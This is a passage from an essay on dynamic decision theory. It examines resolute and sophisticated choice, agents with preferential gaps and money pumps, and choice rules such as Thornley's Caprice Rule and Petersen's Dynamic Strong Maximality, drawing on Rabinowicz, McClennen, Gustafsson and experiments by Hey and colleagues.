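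McClennen objected that this begs the question. He argued that someone who rejects independence already thinks that swapping equally good prizes inside a lottery can matter, so they have no reason to accept the same principle for choices. Seidenfeld responded with a proof that dynamic substitution follows from backward induction and a single stable ordering of plans. He imagined three plans. Two differ only at one later choice, where the agent is indifferent between the options, and the third is worse than both. He argued that since both options are permissible at the later choice, both plans are permissible at the start, so the agent must be indifferent between them.

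Rabinowicz replies that this first step fails. In his example, the later choice is between the gamble and the equally good sum of money, and he considers three ways of treating this tie.

- Under splitting, both plans are feasible, but the agent prefers the plan with the gamble. Only that plan is permissible at the start.
- If the agent considers both moves equally likely, neither plan is feasible, because the agent can't count on completing either.
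- If a plan counts as feasible when the agent *might* complete it, both plans are permissible. But starting either one gives the agent a 5% chance of $5 million and a 5.5% chance of the money. Take the gamble out of the tree and the remaining plan gives an 11% chance of the money. The value of a plan now depends on which other plans are available, so there is no fixed ordering of plans for the rest of the proof to use.

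In *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*, Seidenfeld (2000) replied that an agent with such preferences can't remain indifferent between the two options at every choice node, so its preferences are not stable. In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Rabinowicz (2000) answered that this depends on what stability means, and set out to clarify it. In a further reply, *The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts*, Seidenfeld (2000) constructed a case in which two acts are both permissible in the same sequence of choices although the agent strictly prefers one of them.

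Rabinowicz's criticism of the 1988 proof is correct. Backward induction doesn't determine what an agent will do at a tie, and none of his three ways of settling this makes the whole proof work. Seidenfeld's later result is awkward for agents that violate independence, but it does not restore the original proof. An agent that uses splitting and follows its plans could start with the plan it prefers.

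Seidenfeld's claim about dropping ordering also holds, at least for the agents considered here. An agent with the two utility functions is indifferent between two options only if they score the same on both functions. Replacing one such option with the other then leaves every plan's expected utility unchanged on both functions, so the agent satisfies dynamic substitution. This does not help in the souring tree, because the agent is not indifferent between B and A−. The principle therefore does not apply to them, and the agent still has to work out what it would do on Tuesday.

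### Why keep to the plan on Tuesday?

Splitting assumes that the agent will stay with a plan unless it has what Rabinowicz calls "a positive reason for deviation". He notes that Seidenfeld seems unwilling to grant this. The assumption is modest for ties, because the agent gains nothing by switching between equally good moves and it would be strange to expect it to switch.

The "no positive reason" assumption is stronger when there is a gap. An agent that has moved into music has a reason to choose A−, the $59,000 salary, and the first utility function puts A− nine points ahead of B. But the agent doesn't prefer A− overall. So for gaps, "no positive reason" has to mean "no strict preference", and an agent might well act on the salary without making a mistake by its own standards.

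Suppose two agents have reached Tuesday in the sweetening tree with the same preferences and the same options, B and A+. One planned to keep B and does; the other planned to get the raise and accepts it. Only their plans explain the difference. Following a plan in this way is a form of resoluteness, even though Rabinowicz presents it as part of sophisticated choice. It is a weak form because the plan never makes the agent act against a strict preference, whereas a fully resolute agent may have to. It is consistent with Gustafsson's principle of separability as long as departing from the plan would also have been permissible. The plan then affects which option the agent takes without changing which options are permissible.

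Whether the prediction is sound therefore depends on the agent. If it reliably follows its plans when it has no preference against doing so, it can use ordinary foresight to predict on Monday that it will keep B. If it doesn't, splitting gives it false confidence, and it may end up with A−, as the naive chooser does. Another of Rabinowicz's articles, *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), defends a policy of "wise choice", in which an agent looks ahead but may also adjust its later preferences to the plan it chose. This goes further than splitting, which leaves the preferences unchanged.

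An agent that doubts its own reliability can still do well in the two basic trees. It can keep A in the souring tree, and in the sweetening tree it can exchange A for B and then take either option. But in Hammond's tree, whatever the agent does on Monday, to do well it has to turn down an offer on Tuesday that its preferences permit it to accept, and only its decision on Monday can rule out accepting it.

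## What does resolute choice ask of the agent?

Splitting relies on only a weak kind of resoluteness. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a stronger kind in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In *Rethinking rational cooperation* (1998), he sums up the book's argument that the standard theory of expected utility needs to allow for agents who can coordinate with their future selves and follow plans they have deliberately adopted.

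### Cooperation between selves

McClennen treats an agent that chooses at several times as a series of selves. *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* (Gold, 2013) describes the usual decision-theoretic picture, in which the present self can control a later one only by changing its incentives or its options. McClennen thinks the selves can also cooperate. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 1998) quotes his claim that an agent can achieve "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves".

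Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* illustrates the idea with Irene, who wants to diet but knows that she will give in when the time comes. She could have her dentist wire her jaw shut to prevent this. Her earlier and later selves place different values on dieting without the wiring, giving in, and having her jaw wired.

| Outcome | Irene when she plans | Irene when she eats |
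|---|---|---|
| Stick to the diet | 5 | 3 |
| Have her jaw wired shut | 4 | 1 |
| Abandon the diet | 1 | 5 |

If Irene is a sophisticated chooser, she expects to abandon the diet unless her jaw is wired shut. She compares a wired jaw (4) with an abandoned diet (1) and goes to the dentist. But both selves would do better if she stuck to the diet without the wiring. The earlier self would get 5 instead of 4, and the later self 3 instead of 1. McClennen defends keeping to a plan because both selves do better than they would if Irene could not rely on herself.

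The difficulty is that once Irene has stayed away from the dentist, her later self can get 5 by abandoning the diet. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief may keep her on the diet, since she knows she has got off lightly. The chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* also answers more generally that planning saves scarce resources both selves value. This gives both selves a reason to want Irene to be someone who keeps her plans, but it is less clear that it gives the later self a reason to keep this particular plan.

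An agent with a stable preferential gap has an easier problem, because its selves have the same preferences. In the forcing pump, the rule of precaution leads it to accept the first offer and end up with A−. If it could rely on a plan to decline all four offers, it would keep A, which every one of its selves prefers. McClennen's argument therefore applies in the forcing pump, but it has less force in the single-souring tree, where a cautious agent keeps A. If that agent could rely on a plan for B, it would have a second acceptable result, but neither of its selves prefers B to A.

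### Acting against a preference

On Piper's reading, adopting a plan also shapes the agent's later preferences, and Gustafsson reads parts of McClennen's work the same way. If that is right, a successful plan leaves Irene wanting to diet when she sits down to eat. In David Gauthier's version of resolute choice, the agent may still want to abandon the diet but ought to stick to it anyway.

Gauthier had already defended a similar idea about cooperation between people. In *Morals by Agreement*, which McClennen discusses in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, he argued that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility. Gustafsson cites a 1996 work in which Gauthier holds that an agent has a reason to go through with a plan if following it now is better than what the agent could have expected if it had never adopted the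 plan.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how much resolute choice can demand. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The payment depends only on your intention, so by the afternoon drinking gets you nothing except a day of illness. On Gauthier's comparison you should still drink, because being ill with a million dollars is better than never having formed the plan.

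Gustafsson replies, citing Michael Bratman, that this comparison with a life without the million no longer applies by the afternoon, when the alternative to drinking is having the million and not being ill, which you prefer. He concludes that acting against your preference at the time of choice is irrational if that preference already takes account of everything you care about.

Even if Gauthier's comparison were sound, it would not give an agent with a preferential gap a reason to keep B in the souring tree. Without the plan, the agent could have kept A, and it does not prefer B to A. Letting a plan break ties therefore needs a different justification.

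### Looking back at the rest of the tree

Myopic, naive and sophisticated choosers all satisfy separability, because they consider only the options they can still reach. An agent that precommits can satisfy it too, because a binding act changes which options are available later. Gauthier's resolute agent does not satisfy it, because a plan it adopted at an earlier node can make it wrong to take the option it now prefers.

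Jaffray gives an example in which giving up separability benefits the agent. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Daniel Ellsberg found that most people prefer a $100 bet on red to a $100 bet on black, apparently because they know the chance of red. Suppose someone with this preference can choose between two routes, with stakes added here for illustration.

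- The direct route pays $1 for certain. It pays another $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.
- On the indirect route, the person sees the coin land and then picks a bet. One option is $100 on red. The other is $2 for certain plus $100 on black after heads, or on yellow after tails.

The direct route gives a one-in-three chance of the $100, whatever the mix of black and yellow. A sophisticated chooser expects that on the indirect route it would bet on red, which also gives a one-in-three chance of $100 but without the extra dollar, so it takes the direct route. Yet if it took the indirect route and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, it would win the $100 in the same cases as on the direct route and always get $1 more. A resolute chooser can carry out that plan, but after the coin lands it must turn down the bet on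 red, which by then it prefers.

Jaffray then changes the tree so that the second option after tails is also a bet on black, and the direct route pays nothing. The best plan at the start is now to bet on red however the coin lands. The options after heads are the same as before, but the resolute chooser now picks red instead of black. Its choice after heads therefore depends on the options it would have had after tails, which violates separability.

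### Two agents that turn down every offer

Whether a plan must overrule a preference depends on the preferences. The agent with cyclic preferences from earlier holds P but prefers Q to P, R to Q, and P to R. Gustafsson describes a pump that exploits such an agent even if it looks ahead. The agent gets up to three offers, and they stop once it accepts one. The first is P−, a slightly worse version of P that the agent still prefers to R. The second is R and the third is Q. If it declines all three, it keeps P.

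At the third offer the agent would accept Q. Declining the second offer would therefore lead to Q, and the agent prefers R to Q, so it would accept R. Declining the first offer would then lead to R, and the agent prefers P− to R, so it accepts P− at once.

A resolute agent could instead plan to decline everything and keep P. An agent with a gap could make the same kind of plan in the forcing pump, where the offers are A−, A−−, B and B−. The table compares each offer with what the agent keeps by following its plan.

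| Offer | Cyclic preferences, planning to keep P | Preferential gap, planning to keep A |
|---|---|---|
| First | Declines P−, prefers P | Declines A−, prefers A |
| Second | Declines R, prefers P | Declines A−−, prefers A |
| Third | Declines Q, although it prefers Q | Declines B, has a gap between B and A |
| Fourth | No offer | Declines B−, has a gap between B− and A |

The agent with cyclic preferences has to act against a strict preference at the third offer, and its alternatives are no better. To end up with Q, it must turn down R at the second offer, although it prefers R to Q. To end up with R, it must turn down P− at the first, although it prefers P− to R. The agent with a gap never has to act against a strict preference. In the single-souring tree, too, a plan for music only requires it to choose B over A− on Tuesday, and it prefers neither to the other.

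This holds beyond these examples. If an agent's preferences don't change and it adopts a plan whose result is maximal among all the results it could reach, it will never strictly prefer a result it can reach later to the plan's result, because the later result was already available when it adopted the plan. The argument also covers trees with chance nodes if the agent judges lotteries by expected utility on a set of utility functions, because a better continuation at any node it might reach would have made the whole plan better at the start. The argument fails for cyclic preferences because the agent strictly prefers another result to each of P, P−, Q and R, so none of them is maximal. It also fails for the person with the urn because they don't judge bets by expected utility.

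The term "resolute choice" covers two different policies. A counter-preferential agent follows its plan whatever it now prefers. A tie-breaking agent follows its plan only when it does not prefer to do something else. Formal rules such as the Caprice Rule and Dynamic Strong Maximality rest on this second idea. The tie-breaking agent would not drink the toxin, and so would not get the million. But tie-breaking is enough for an agent with preference gaps to avoid dominated results in the trees above.

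### Gustafsson's objections

Gustafsson distinguishes six ways of being resolute and rejects all of them as defences against money-pump arguments. His objection to Gauthier's version is that it is irrational to choose against one's preference, but he grants that this objection does not apply to a tie-breaking plan.

Two more of the six change the agent or its situation. When an agent adopts a plan, it might revise its preferences so that it wants to follow the plan, or it might lose the ability to do anything else. Gustafsson thinks that if an agent must revise its preferences to avoid being exploited, they were bad to begin with. Losing the ability to deviate seems unrealistic, since people can usually break a plan after making it. Both methods also change the decision tree, because adopting a plan that alters later preferences or removes later options is a further option at the first node.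 An exploiter could choose a case where that option doesn't exist or isn't worth taking. These objections don't apply to the tie-breaking agent, which has the same gap on Tuesday as on Monday and could take A− if it wanted to.

The agent might instead care about keeping its plans. Gustafsson first considers a second-order preference for being steadfast, and replies that anything the agent cares about belongs among its ordinary preferences. He then considers ordinary preferences over outcomes described in more detail, such as "B, having kept to my plan" and "A−, having abandoned it". He thinks it is irrational to care about such differences for their own sake. The agent's reasons for adopting the plan may no longer apply, and an opportunity it has already lost is a sunk cost.

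The past does sometimes seem to matter. Mark Machina gives the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Once the coin has landed in Abigail's favour, the mother prefers to give Abigail the treat. Gustafsson answers that she cares about fairness, and that giving the treat to the other child would now be unfair. This is a good account of the mother's preference, but a tie-breaking agent doesn't need a preference of that kind, because it can use its plan as another agent uses a coin, without valuing the plan itself.

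That leaves tie-breaking itself, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach. He considers an agent in the forcing pump that planned to keep A and has reached the fourth offer, B−. On Monday it presumably rejected the plan ending in B− because a plan ending in B, which is better, was available. But B is no longer available, and the agent does not prefer A to B−, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in accepting B−.

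Gustafsson is probably right about that, but the agent can avoid the loss just by keeping to its plan, and his objection doesn't show that doing so is a mistake. To block his argument for completeness, the agent's defender must also show that abandoning the plan would be irrational. Otherwise the rule of precaution still follows from Gustafsson's premises, and the agent is still required to accept A− at the first offer.

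Gustafsson's premises imply that an agent that declines all four offers chooses irrationally at the first and third, even though it keeps its $60,000 and never takes something it likes less than what its plan will give it. He would blame the preferences, since they make rational choice lead to a loss. But another agent with the same preferences avoids the loss through a harmless habit, which seems a better reason to doubt the rule of precaution than to blame the preferences.

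### Does a past plan give a reason?

A defender of resolute choice who says the agent is required to keep the plan needs a reason for keeping it that still holds on Tuesday. Gustafsson denies that there is one, citing John Broome for the claim that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to carry it out.

Broome's example of incommensurable options, which the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, makes that claim attractive. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Broome assumes that submission to God and Isaac's life are too different to rank, so it is permissible for Abraham to set out. At the foot of the mountain he can still turn back, but this is worse than never having gone, because he has already damaged the trust between himself and Isaac. Yet turning back and going on are also incommensurable.

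Abraham's case has the same structure as the single-souring tree, but more is at stake. A resolute Abraham who has set out to obey goes through with the sacrifice. If his earlier decision were a reason, it would be a reason to kill his son, and it is hard to believe that turning back would be irrational just because he had decided otherwise that morning. The example therefore counts against the view that rationality requires agents to follow their plans. It does not show that plans are useless for breaking ties in general, because Abraham has an obvious reason to think again before an act he cannot undo.

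Brian Hedden holds a more general view, time-slice rationality, on which what is rational for you now depends only on your present state of mind, so an intention you formed yesterday has no special authority today. Gustafsson discusses a defence that Hedden draws from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Hedden argues that we don't usually conclude that either player is irrational, so we shouldn't conclude it about a person whose successive selves bring about a result that all of them regret.

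Gustafsson answers that the players in the dilemma want different things. But the selves in a money pump have the same preferences, and each knows what the earlier ones did, so they should have no trouble coordinating. This is a fair reply to Hedden, but it also helps the tie-breaking agent. If like-minded selves should be able to coordinate, a shared plan is an obvious way to do it, and the agent can follow one without changing its preferences. A failure to coordinate would then be a poor reason to condemn those preferences.

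Bratman's own theory of planning explains why a plan might matter without being one more consideration to weigh. People have limited time and attention, and they need to know what they will do later so they can arrange other things around it. A musician who might return to accountancy any morning can't sensibly sign a lease near the orchestra. A plan to remain a musician makes it sensible to sign. The lease may then create new reasons to stay, but those reasons come from the lease, not the plan.

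Richard Holton adds an account of why it can be rational not to reopen a decision. The agent that planned for music has learned nothing new by Tuesday, so reconsidering would leave it with the same gap. It would gain little and risk ending up with A−. The agent has to answer Tuesday's offer, but it can decline without repeating the comparison, as someone who has decided to skip dessert can decline the menu. This account is convincing when the stakes are modest and nothing has changed, but much less so for Abraham.

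Ruth Chang goes further than either, holding that when the reasons for two options leave the choice open, a person can create a new reason for one of them by committing to it. This would give the agent a real reason to keep B on Tuesday, though it would not help Gauthier's agent, whose preference already settles the matter. But if the new reason makes the agent prefer B to A−, then adopting the plan has changed the agent's preferences, and Gustafsson's objection to revision applies again.

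The tie-breaking agent doesn't need Chang's stronger claim. On Tuesday it has to take one of two options, and its preferences don't determine which. Tossing a coin would be acceptable, so following the plan must be too. A habit of following plans is better than a habit of tossing coins because it keeps the agent from dominated results. This advantage makes the plan worth following, but it doesn't make departing from the plan on a particular Tuesday irrational.

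### Can anyone choose this way?

An agent who plans to choose resolutely has to be right about their own resolve. Peter Hammond's example of a possible drug addict, which Hey and Lotito (2007) discuss in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, shows the danger of being wrong. The person would most like to try the drug and then stop, and would least like to become addicted. Once addicted, they will prefer to carry on. A sophisticated chooser never starts. A resolute chooser starts and stops as planned, but someone who wrongly believes they are resolute becomes an addict.

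Jaffray accepts that resolute choice may not be psychologically feasible, and looks for ways to build it into tools that help people make decisions. Picking the best plan at the start and never revising it would require comparing every plan in the decision tree, which may take too much computation, and would amount to what he calls a "dictatorship of the initial Self". He instead proposes weaker forms of cooperation between successive selves, on the grounds that they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from each other.

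Justifiable choice is the weakest of these. Each self promises only to avoid decisions that aren't part of any undominated plan. The agent removes those branches, then applies ordinary backward induction to what remains. Even this rules out money pumps and paying to avoid information. In the career trees, it would remove every choice that leads to a dominated result: taking A− on Tuesday in the souring tree, keeping A in the sweetening tree, and taking either A− or B− in Hammond's two-day tree.

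This is no longer enough when the tree has chance nodes. Jaffray gives an example where every branch belongs to some undominated plan, yet the agent combines branches from different plans into a dominated one. His stronger procedure therefore keeps track of whole plans. It assigns several sets of probabilities to the possible events, finds the plan with the highest expected gain for each set, and works backwards through the tree using only parts of those plans. At each node the agent picks the part it likes best, and the resulting plan is always undominated.

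Jaffray doubts that people would cooperate without limit, so he also describes a version in which each self accepts at most a fixed loss relative to the best plan it could otherwise enforce. If some self rejects every available plan, the procedure fails. This failure is less of a risk for an agent with a gap, because an undominated plan never requires a later self to accept something it likes less overall.

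Experiments suggest that quite a few people follow their initial plans. In a 2009 study in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty*, Hey and Lotito gave 50 students at the University of York twelve decision trees. In one, students could take a lottery that paid £31 with a 25% chance and £1 otherwise. Or they could take a 25% chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50, and otherwise get nothing.

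At the start, some people prefer a 20% chance of £50 to everything else on offer, but they would prefer the certain £30 if they reached the second choice. If they are naive, they aim for the £50 gamble and then take the £30; if resolute, they take the gamble as planned; and if sophisticated, they choose the first lottery, because they know they would later take the £30. Since people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, Hey and Lotito also had the students bid for the right to play each tree, and worked out which type best fitted each student's 24 choices and bids.

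Hey and Panaccione's *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2009), published in 2011 as *Dynamic decision making*, used a simpler task with 71 subjects in Rome. In each of 27 problems, a subject divided €40 between left and right. A random draw with known probabilities selected one side, and the subject divided the money on that side again. A second draw selected one of those two amounts as the winnings for that problem. After all 27 problems, the subject received their winnings from one of them, chosen at random.

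One of Hey and Panaccione's illustrative sets of preferences shows how the types differ when the likelier side always has a 60% chance. A naive and a resolute subject with these preferences both start by putting €25.55 on the likelier side. If that side comes up, the resolute subject then puts €18.33 on the likelier of the next two options, as planned, while the naive subject reconsiders and divides the money equally.

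| Best-fitting type | York, 50 students | Rome, 71 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 20 (40%) | 39 (55%) |
| Sophisticated | 5 (10%) | 16 (23%) |
| Naive | 25 (50%) | 9 (13%) |
| Myopic | Not tested | 7 (10%) |

The last two figures for Rome come from the paper's results section; its conclusion swaps them. The shares are also less certain than they look. People who maximise expected utility behave the same way whether they are naive, resolute or sophisticated, so their label means little. Among the 28 York students whose preferences clearly departed from expected utility, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and one sophisticated. In Rome, 24 of the 35 such subjects were resolute. One type fitted significantly better than the others at the 5% level for only about half of the Rome subjects, and 61% of those were resolute.

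Both teams were surprised to find so many resolute subjects. Hey and Lotito suspect that their design helped, because students had to spend 15 minutes on each set of four trees and could practise as much as they liked. Naive choice was the most common type in York but rare in Rome, so neither study gives a reliable estimate for people in general. *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, by Caferra, Hey and colleagues, and *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* extend this kind of classification to choices with unknown probabilities, as in Jaffray's urn.

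The York and Rome experiments test choice under risk, not preferential gaps. Both rely on a model in which each subject has complete preferences, described by a formula that gives every lottery a value. A subject who couldn't compare two lotteries would seem to choose erratically. The results bear more directly on counter-preferential resoluteness, since on the fitted model the resolute subjects followed plans they would later have wanted to change. If people can do that, it should be easier for them to keep to a plan when they have no preference against it. But the subjects may never have felt a contrary preference, and may have stuck with their first answer without thinking again.

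A direct test would start with people who have a gap in their preferences, such as those who can't choose between two prizes even after a small improvement to one of them. Some would choose B over A, and others would get B by chance. The experimenter would then offer everyone A− in exchange for B. If the first group refused more often, their earlier choice would be the likely explanation.

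## Which choice rules are proved to avoid dominated plans?

A tie-breaking agent still needs to know which plans it may adopt and what it may do at each later choice. For agents with preferential gaps, Thornley's Caprice Rule covers whole series of trades, and Sami Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality also covers each choice along the way.

### The Caprice Rule

Thornley put forward the Caprice Rule in a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, in which John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences tend to make commitments that complete them. Thornley objected that they had considered only the veto rule, applied to one offer at a time. His alternative has two parts:

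- Do not make a series of trades that ends in X if another available series ends in some Y that scores at least as high as X on all of your utility functions and higher on at least one.
- Choose arbitrarily among the series that remain.

The name comes from a similar rule that Brian Weatherson proposed for agents with several probability functions. For example, someone who can only put the chance of rain between 30% and 60% may be unable to rank a picnic against a trip to the cinema, even if they know exactly how much they would enjoy each one with and without rain. Thornley's agent has several utility functions instead.

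In the single-souring tree, the agent can end up with A (60 points on both functions), B (50 and 70) or A− (59 on both). A scores higher than A− on both functions, so the agent must not exchange twice. It may keep A, or exchange once and keep B. In the single-sweetening tree, A+ scores 61 on both functions, so the agent must take B on Monday rather than keep A. It may then stay in music or accept the raise.

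The rule works only if the agent keeps applying it to the whole tree. If the agent started afresh on Tuesday while holding B, the two remaining series would end in B and A−, and the rule would permit both. So on Tuesday the agent must still count A among its alternatives, although it can no longer get A. The Caprice Rule thus leads to Thornley's earlier policy of refusing anything the agent likes less than an option it has already turned down. That policy alone is weaker than the rule. In the sweetening tree, an agent that keeps A on Monday has turned down only B, which it doesn't prefer to A, so it can miss the raise without breaking the policy.

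The Caprice Rule avoids dominated plans by definition, since it forbids them. If the tree is finite, it also always permits at least one plan, because strict preferences based on a set of utility functions can't form a cycle. But the agent chooses one step at a time and may reconsider at every step. The rule leaves open how such an agent ends up following a permitted plan.

### Preferences that need not be transitive

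Petersen addresses that question in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He also drops the assumption that preferences are transitive, which the Caprice Rule makes by representing an agent with a set of utility functions.

Transitivity can require an agent to have an opinion it lacks. Suppose you like job X at least as much as job Y, and Y at least as much as Z, but have never managed to compare X with Z. Transitivity requires you to like X at least as much as Z. Richard Bradley argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) that since rationality doesn't require complete preferences, it doesn't require transitive ones either.

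Bradley requires only a weaker condition, which the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed in 1976. Preferences are *Suzumura consistent* if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict preference. In the example above, an agent may leave X and Z uncompared but may not strictly prefer Z to X. Bossert and Suzumura showed in a 2010 book that preferences satisfy this condition exactly when they can be extended to a complete and transitive ordering without giving any of them up.

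Maximality is too lenient for preferences of this kind. Suppose an agent is indifferent between X and Y, strictly prefers Z to Y, and has a gap between X and Z. The agent strictly prefers nothing to X, so X is maximal. But X is exactly as good as Y, which the agent should reject. Bradley's own rule, strong maximality, removes options in steps:

1. Remove every option that the agent likes strictly less than another. Here Y goes, because the agent prefers Z.
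2. Remove every remaining option that the agent finds exactly as good as one it has removed. Here X goes, because it ties with Y.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing more goes. Here only Z is left.

When preferences are transitive, the second step never removes any options, because an agent that is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Z to Y also prefers Z to X. So in the career example, strong maximality permits the same options as ordinary maximality.

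Bradley proved that strong maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. An agent violates this condition if, for example, they are indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, but strictly prefer Z to X. Strong maximality first removes X, because the agent prefers Z. It then removes Y, which ties with X, and Z, which ties with Y, so the agent has nothing left to choose.

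### Adding the options that are gone

Strong maximality does not prevent the loss in the souring tree, because B and A− both survive the elimination on Tuesday. Dynamic Strong Maximality adds a second test. An agent at some point in a decision tree may follow a plan only if

- (a) the plan is strongly maximal among the plans the agent can still follow, and
- (b) no other plan was more choiceworthy than it earlier in the tree.

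These tests are simple for an agent with transitive preferences in a tree without chance nodes. Let S be the set of results that the agent could reach at the start, and let R be the set it can still reach. A result x in R passes test (a) if there is no y in R with y ≻ x, and it passes test (b) if there is no y in S with y ≻ x. Everything in R is also in S, so in this case any result that passes test (b) also passes test (a).

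On Tuesday in the souring tree, R contains B and A−, and S also contains A. A− fails test (b) because the agent prefers A, so the agent must keep B. In the sweetening tree, A fails on Monday because the agent prefers A+.

The rule also avoids dominated plans in the harder trees. In Hammond's tree, an agent that kept A must decline B−, because it could have had B, and an agent that took B must decline A−. In Gustafsson's forcing pump, the agent must decline A−, A−− and B−, so it ends up with either A or B instead of the $59,000 it gets under the rule of precaution.

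Self-regulation also compares results with everything the agent could have had, but it restricts only the present choice, so it forbids the move into music in the souring tree. Petersen's rule applies the same standard to Tuesday's choice, which makes the move safe.

### Proofs for myopic and naive agents

Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if no forcing money pump works on it. The agent is *opportunistic* if non-forcing pumps don't work on it either, so that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He proves six propositions about when agents with Suzumura consistent preferences have these properties.

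By Proposition 1, a myopic agent that uses strong maximality is unexploitable in trees without chance nodes. An exploiter could force a loss only through a series of exchanges that the agent's preferences compel and that leave the agent with something worse than it started with. The preferences behind these exchanges would form a cycle containing a strict preference, which Suzumura consistency rules out.

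This protects the agent less than one might expect. Gustafsson's forcing money pump works on agents that look ahead, but a myopic agent holding A turns down the first offer, A−. The losses a myopic agent risks in the two basic trees are non-forcing, so Proposition 1 doesn't cover them.

Proposition 2 is about naive agents that use Dynamic Strong Maximality, again without chance nodes. Suppose a plan passes through some later choice node. The plan is permissible at that node if and only if it was permissible at the start. Petersen calls this property strong dynamic consistency. The proof has two halves:

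1. *A plan that was permissible at the start stays permissible.* As the agent moves through the tree, it loses options but gains none. Since the plan survived elimination against the larger set of plans, it also survives against the smaller set, where there is less to eliminate it. It passes test (b) because no plan was more choiceworthy at the start.
2. *A plan that is permissible later was permissible at the start.* By test (b), no plan was more choiceworthy than this one earlier on. So the agent would have accepted it then too.

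Strong maximality alone is enough for the first half. The second half also needs test (b). Without that test, A− is permissible on Tuesday, even though no sensible agent would have aimed for it on Monday.

The agent can therefore reach every strongly maximal result in the tree and no others. Being able to reach all of them is an advantage over the veto rule, which prevents the loss in the souring tree only by keeping the agent out of music. The agent can also change its mind along the way, because any plan it switches to was permissible at the start. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Petersen's later paper *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, characterises the most permissive preference-based rule for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

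Proposition 2 is compatible with *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012), which examines a wide range of choice rules for agents with imprecise probabilities or utilities, because Petersen's rule is not subtree perfect. A rule is subtree perfect if the right choices in part of a tree never depend on the larger tree around it. Almost no rule other than maximising expected utility has this property in general, though some others do if one restricts the trees or the rules themselves. Under Petersen's rule, the agent could take A− if it faced Tuesday's choice on its own, and it can't only because Monday came first. Petersen makes the agent's earlier and later judgments agree by making the later ones depend on the past.

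Proposition 3 extends the result for naive agents to trees with chance nodes, under three assumptions:

- *Material planning.* The value of a plan at a chance node is the average value of its continuations, weighted by their probabilities. For an agent with gaps, this holds on each of its utility functions.
- *Preference stability.* The agent compares plans in the same way wherever it is in the tree.
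- *Plan-independent probabilities.* The chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

The third assumption is needed because a naive agent judges a continuation as if the event had already happened. If the odds are fixed, a better continuation after some possible event also makes the whole plan better, so the agent's judgments before and after the event agree. If the plan changes the odds, the two judgments can differ. Petersen also assumes that the agent has precise probabilities, so his proofs cover agents with several utility functions but not agents with several probability functions, for whom Weatherson designed his rule.

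### Why splitting is not enough

The remaining propositions are about sophisticated agents that use Rabinowicz's splitting procedure. Proposition 4 states that splitting with strong maximality does not make every Suzumura-consistent agent opportunistic.

Petersen gives two reasons for this. First, strong maximality violates Set Expansion, which says that if two options are both permissible in a set and one of them remains permissible when the set grows, the other must too. In the career example, B and A− are both permissible when they are the only options, but only B remains permissible once A is added. Second, backward induction makes only local comparisons, because at each node the agent considers only what it would get from the branches in front of it.

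In the two-day career trees, splitting still works because the agent compares all of its solutions on Monday, including A, which rules out A−. Splitting can fail when the agent has already discarded the option that would have ruled out a bad result. Suppose an agent prefers Z to Y and Y to X, but has a gap between Z and X because it has never worked out how they compare. These preferences are not transitive, but they are Suzumura consistent. On Monday the agent can take X or wait, and if it waits, it can choose between Y and Z on Tuesday.

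Working backwards, the agent sees that it would choose Z over Y on Tuesday, so it rules out Y. On Monday it therefore compares X only with Z, and because it has a gap between them, it may take X. But it could have had Y, which it strictly prefers to X. If it had compared all three results at once, Y would have eliminated X and Z would have eliminated Y, leaving only Z.

An agent with transitive preferences can't make this mistake, because it would also prefer Z to X. But it can still end up with A− in the souring tree if it reconsiders on Tuesday. Similarly, in an abstract for a talk, *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, Petersen reports that combining ordinary maximality with backward induction does not guarantee dynamic consistency, even if the preferences contain no cycles.

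In trees without chance nodes, a sophisticated agent can avoid this problem by using splitting with Dynamic Strong Maximality instead, which always leads to a strongly maximal result (Proposition 5). In the example, the agent is not permitted to take X, because Y was available and better.

Proposition 6 covers trees with chance nodes. It assumes material planning and preference stability but not plan-independent probabilities. For an agent that uses Petersen's rule with backward induction, a plan is again permissible at the start if and only if it is permissible later.

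He mentions a version of Newcomb's problem, devised by Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus, that this result covers but the result for naive agents does not. In a simple variant, with numbers added for illustration, one transparent box holds $1,000. A second transparent box holds $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only that box on finding it full. Otherwise it is empty. The predictor is right 90% of the time. A plan to take only the second box if it is full, and the $1,000 if it isn't, is worth $900,100 on average, while a plan to take everything you see is worth $101,000.

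A naive chooser adopts the first plan, but once it sees the $1 million it prefers to take both boxes. A sophisticated chooser foresees this, so it treats the first plan as infeasible and adopts the second. Its judgments never conflict, but it follows a plan that is worth much less to it than another plan in the tree. A resolute chooser would carry out the first plan.

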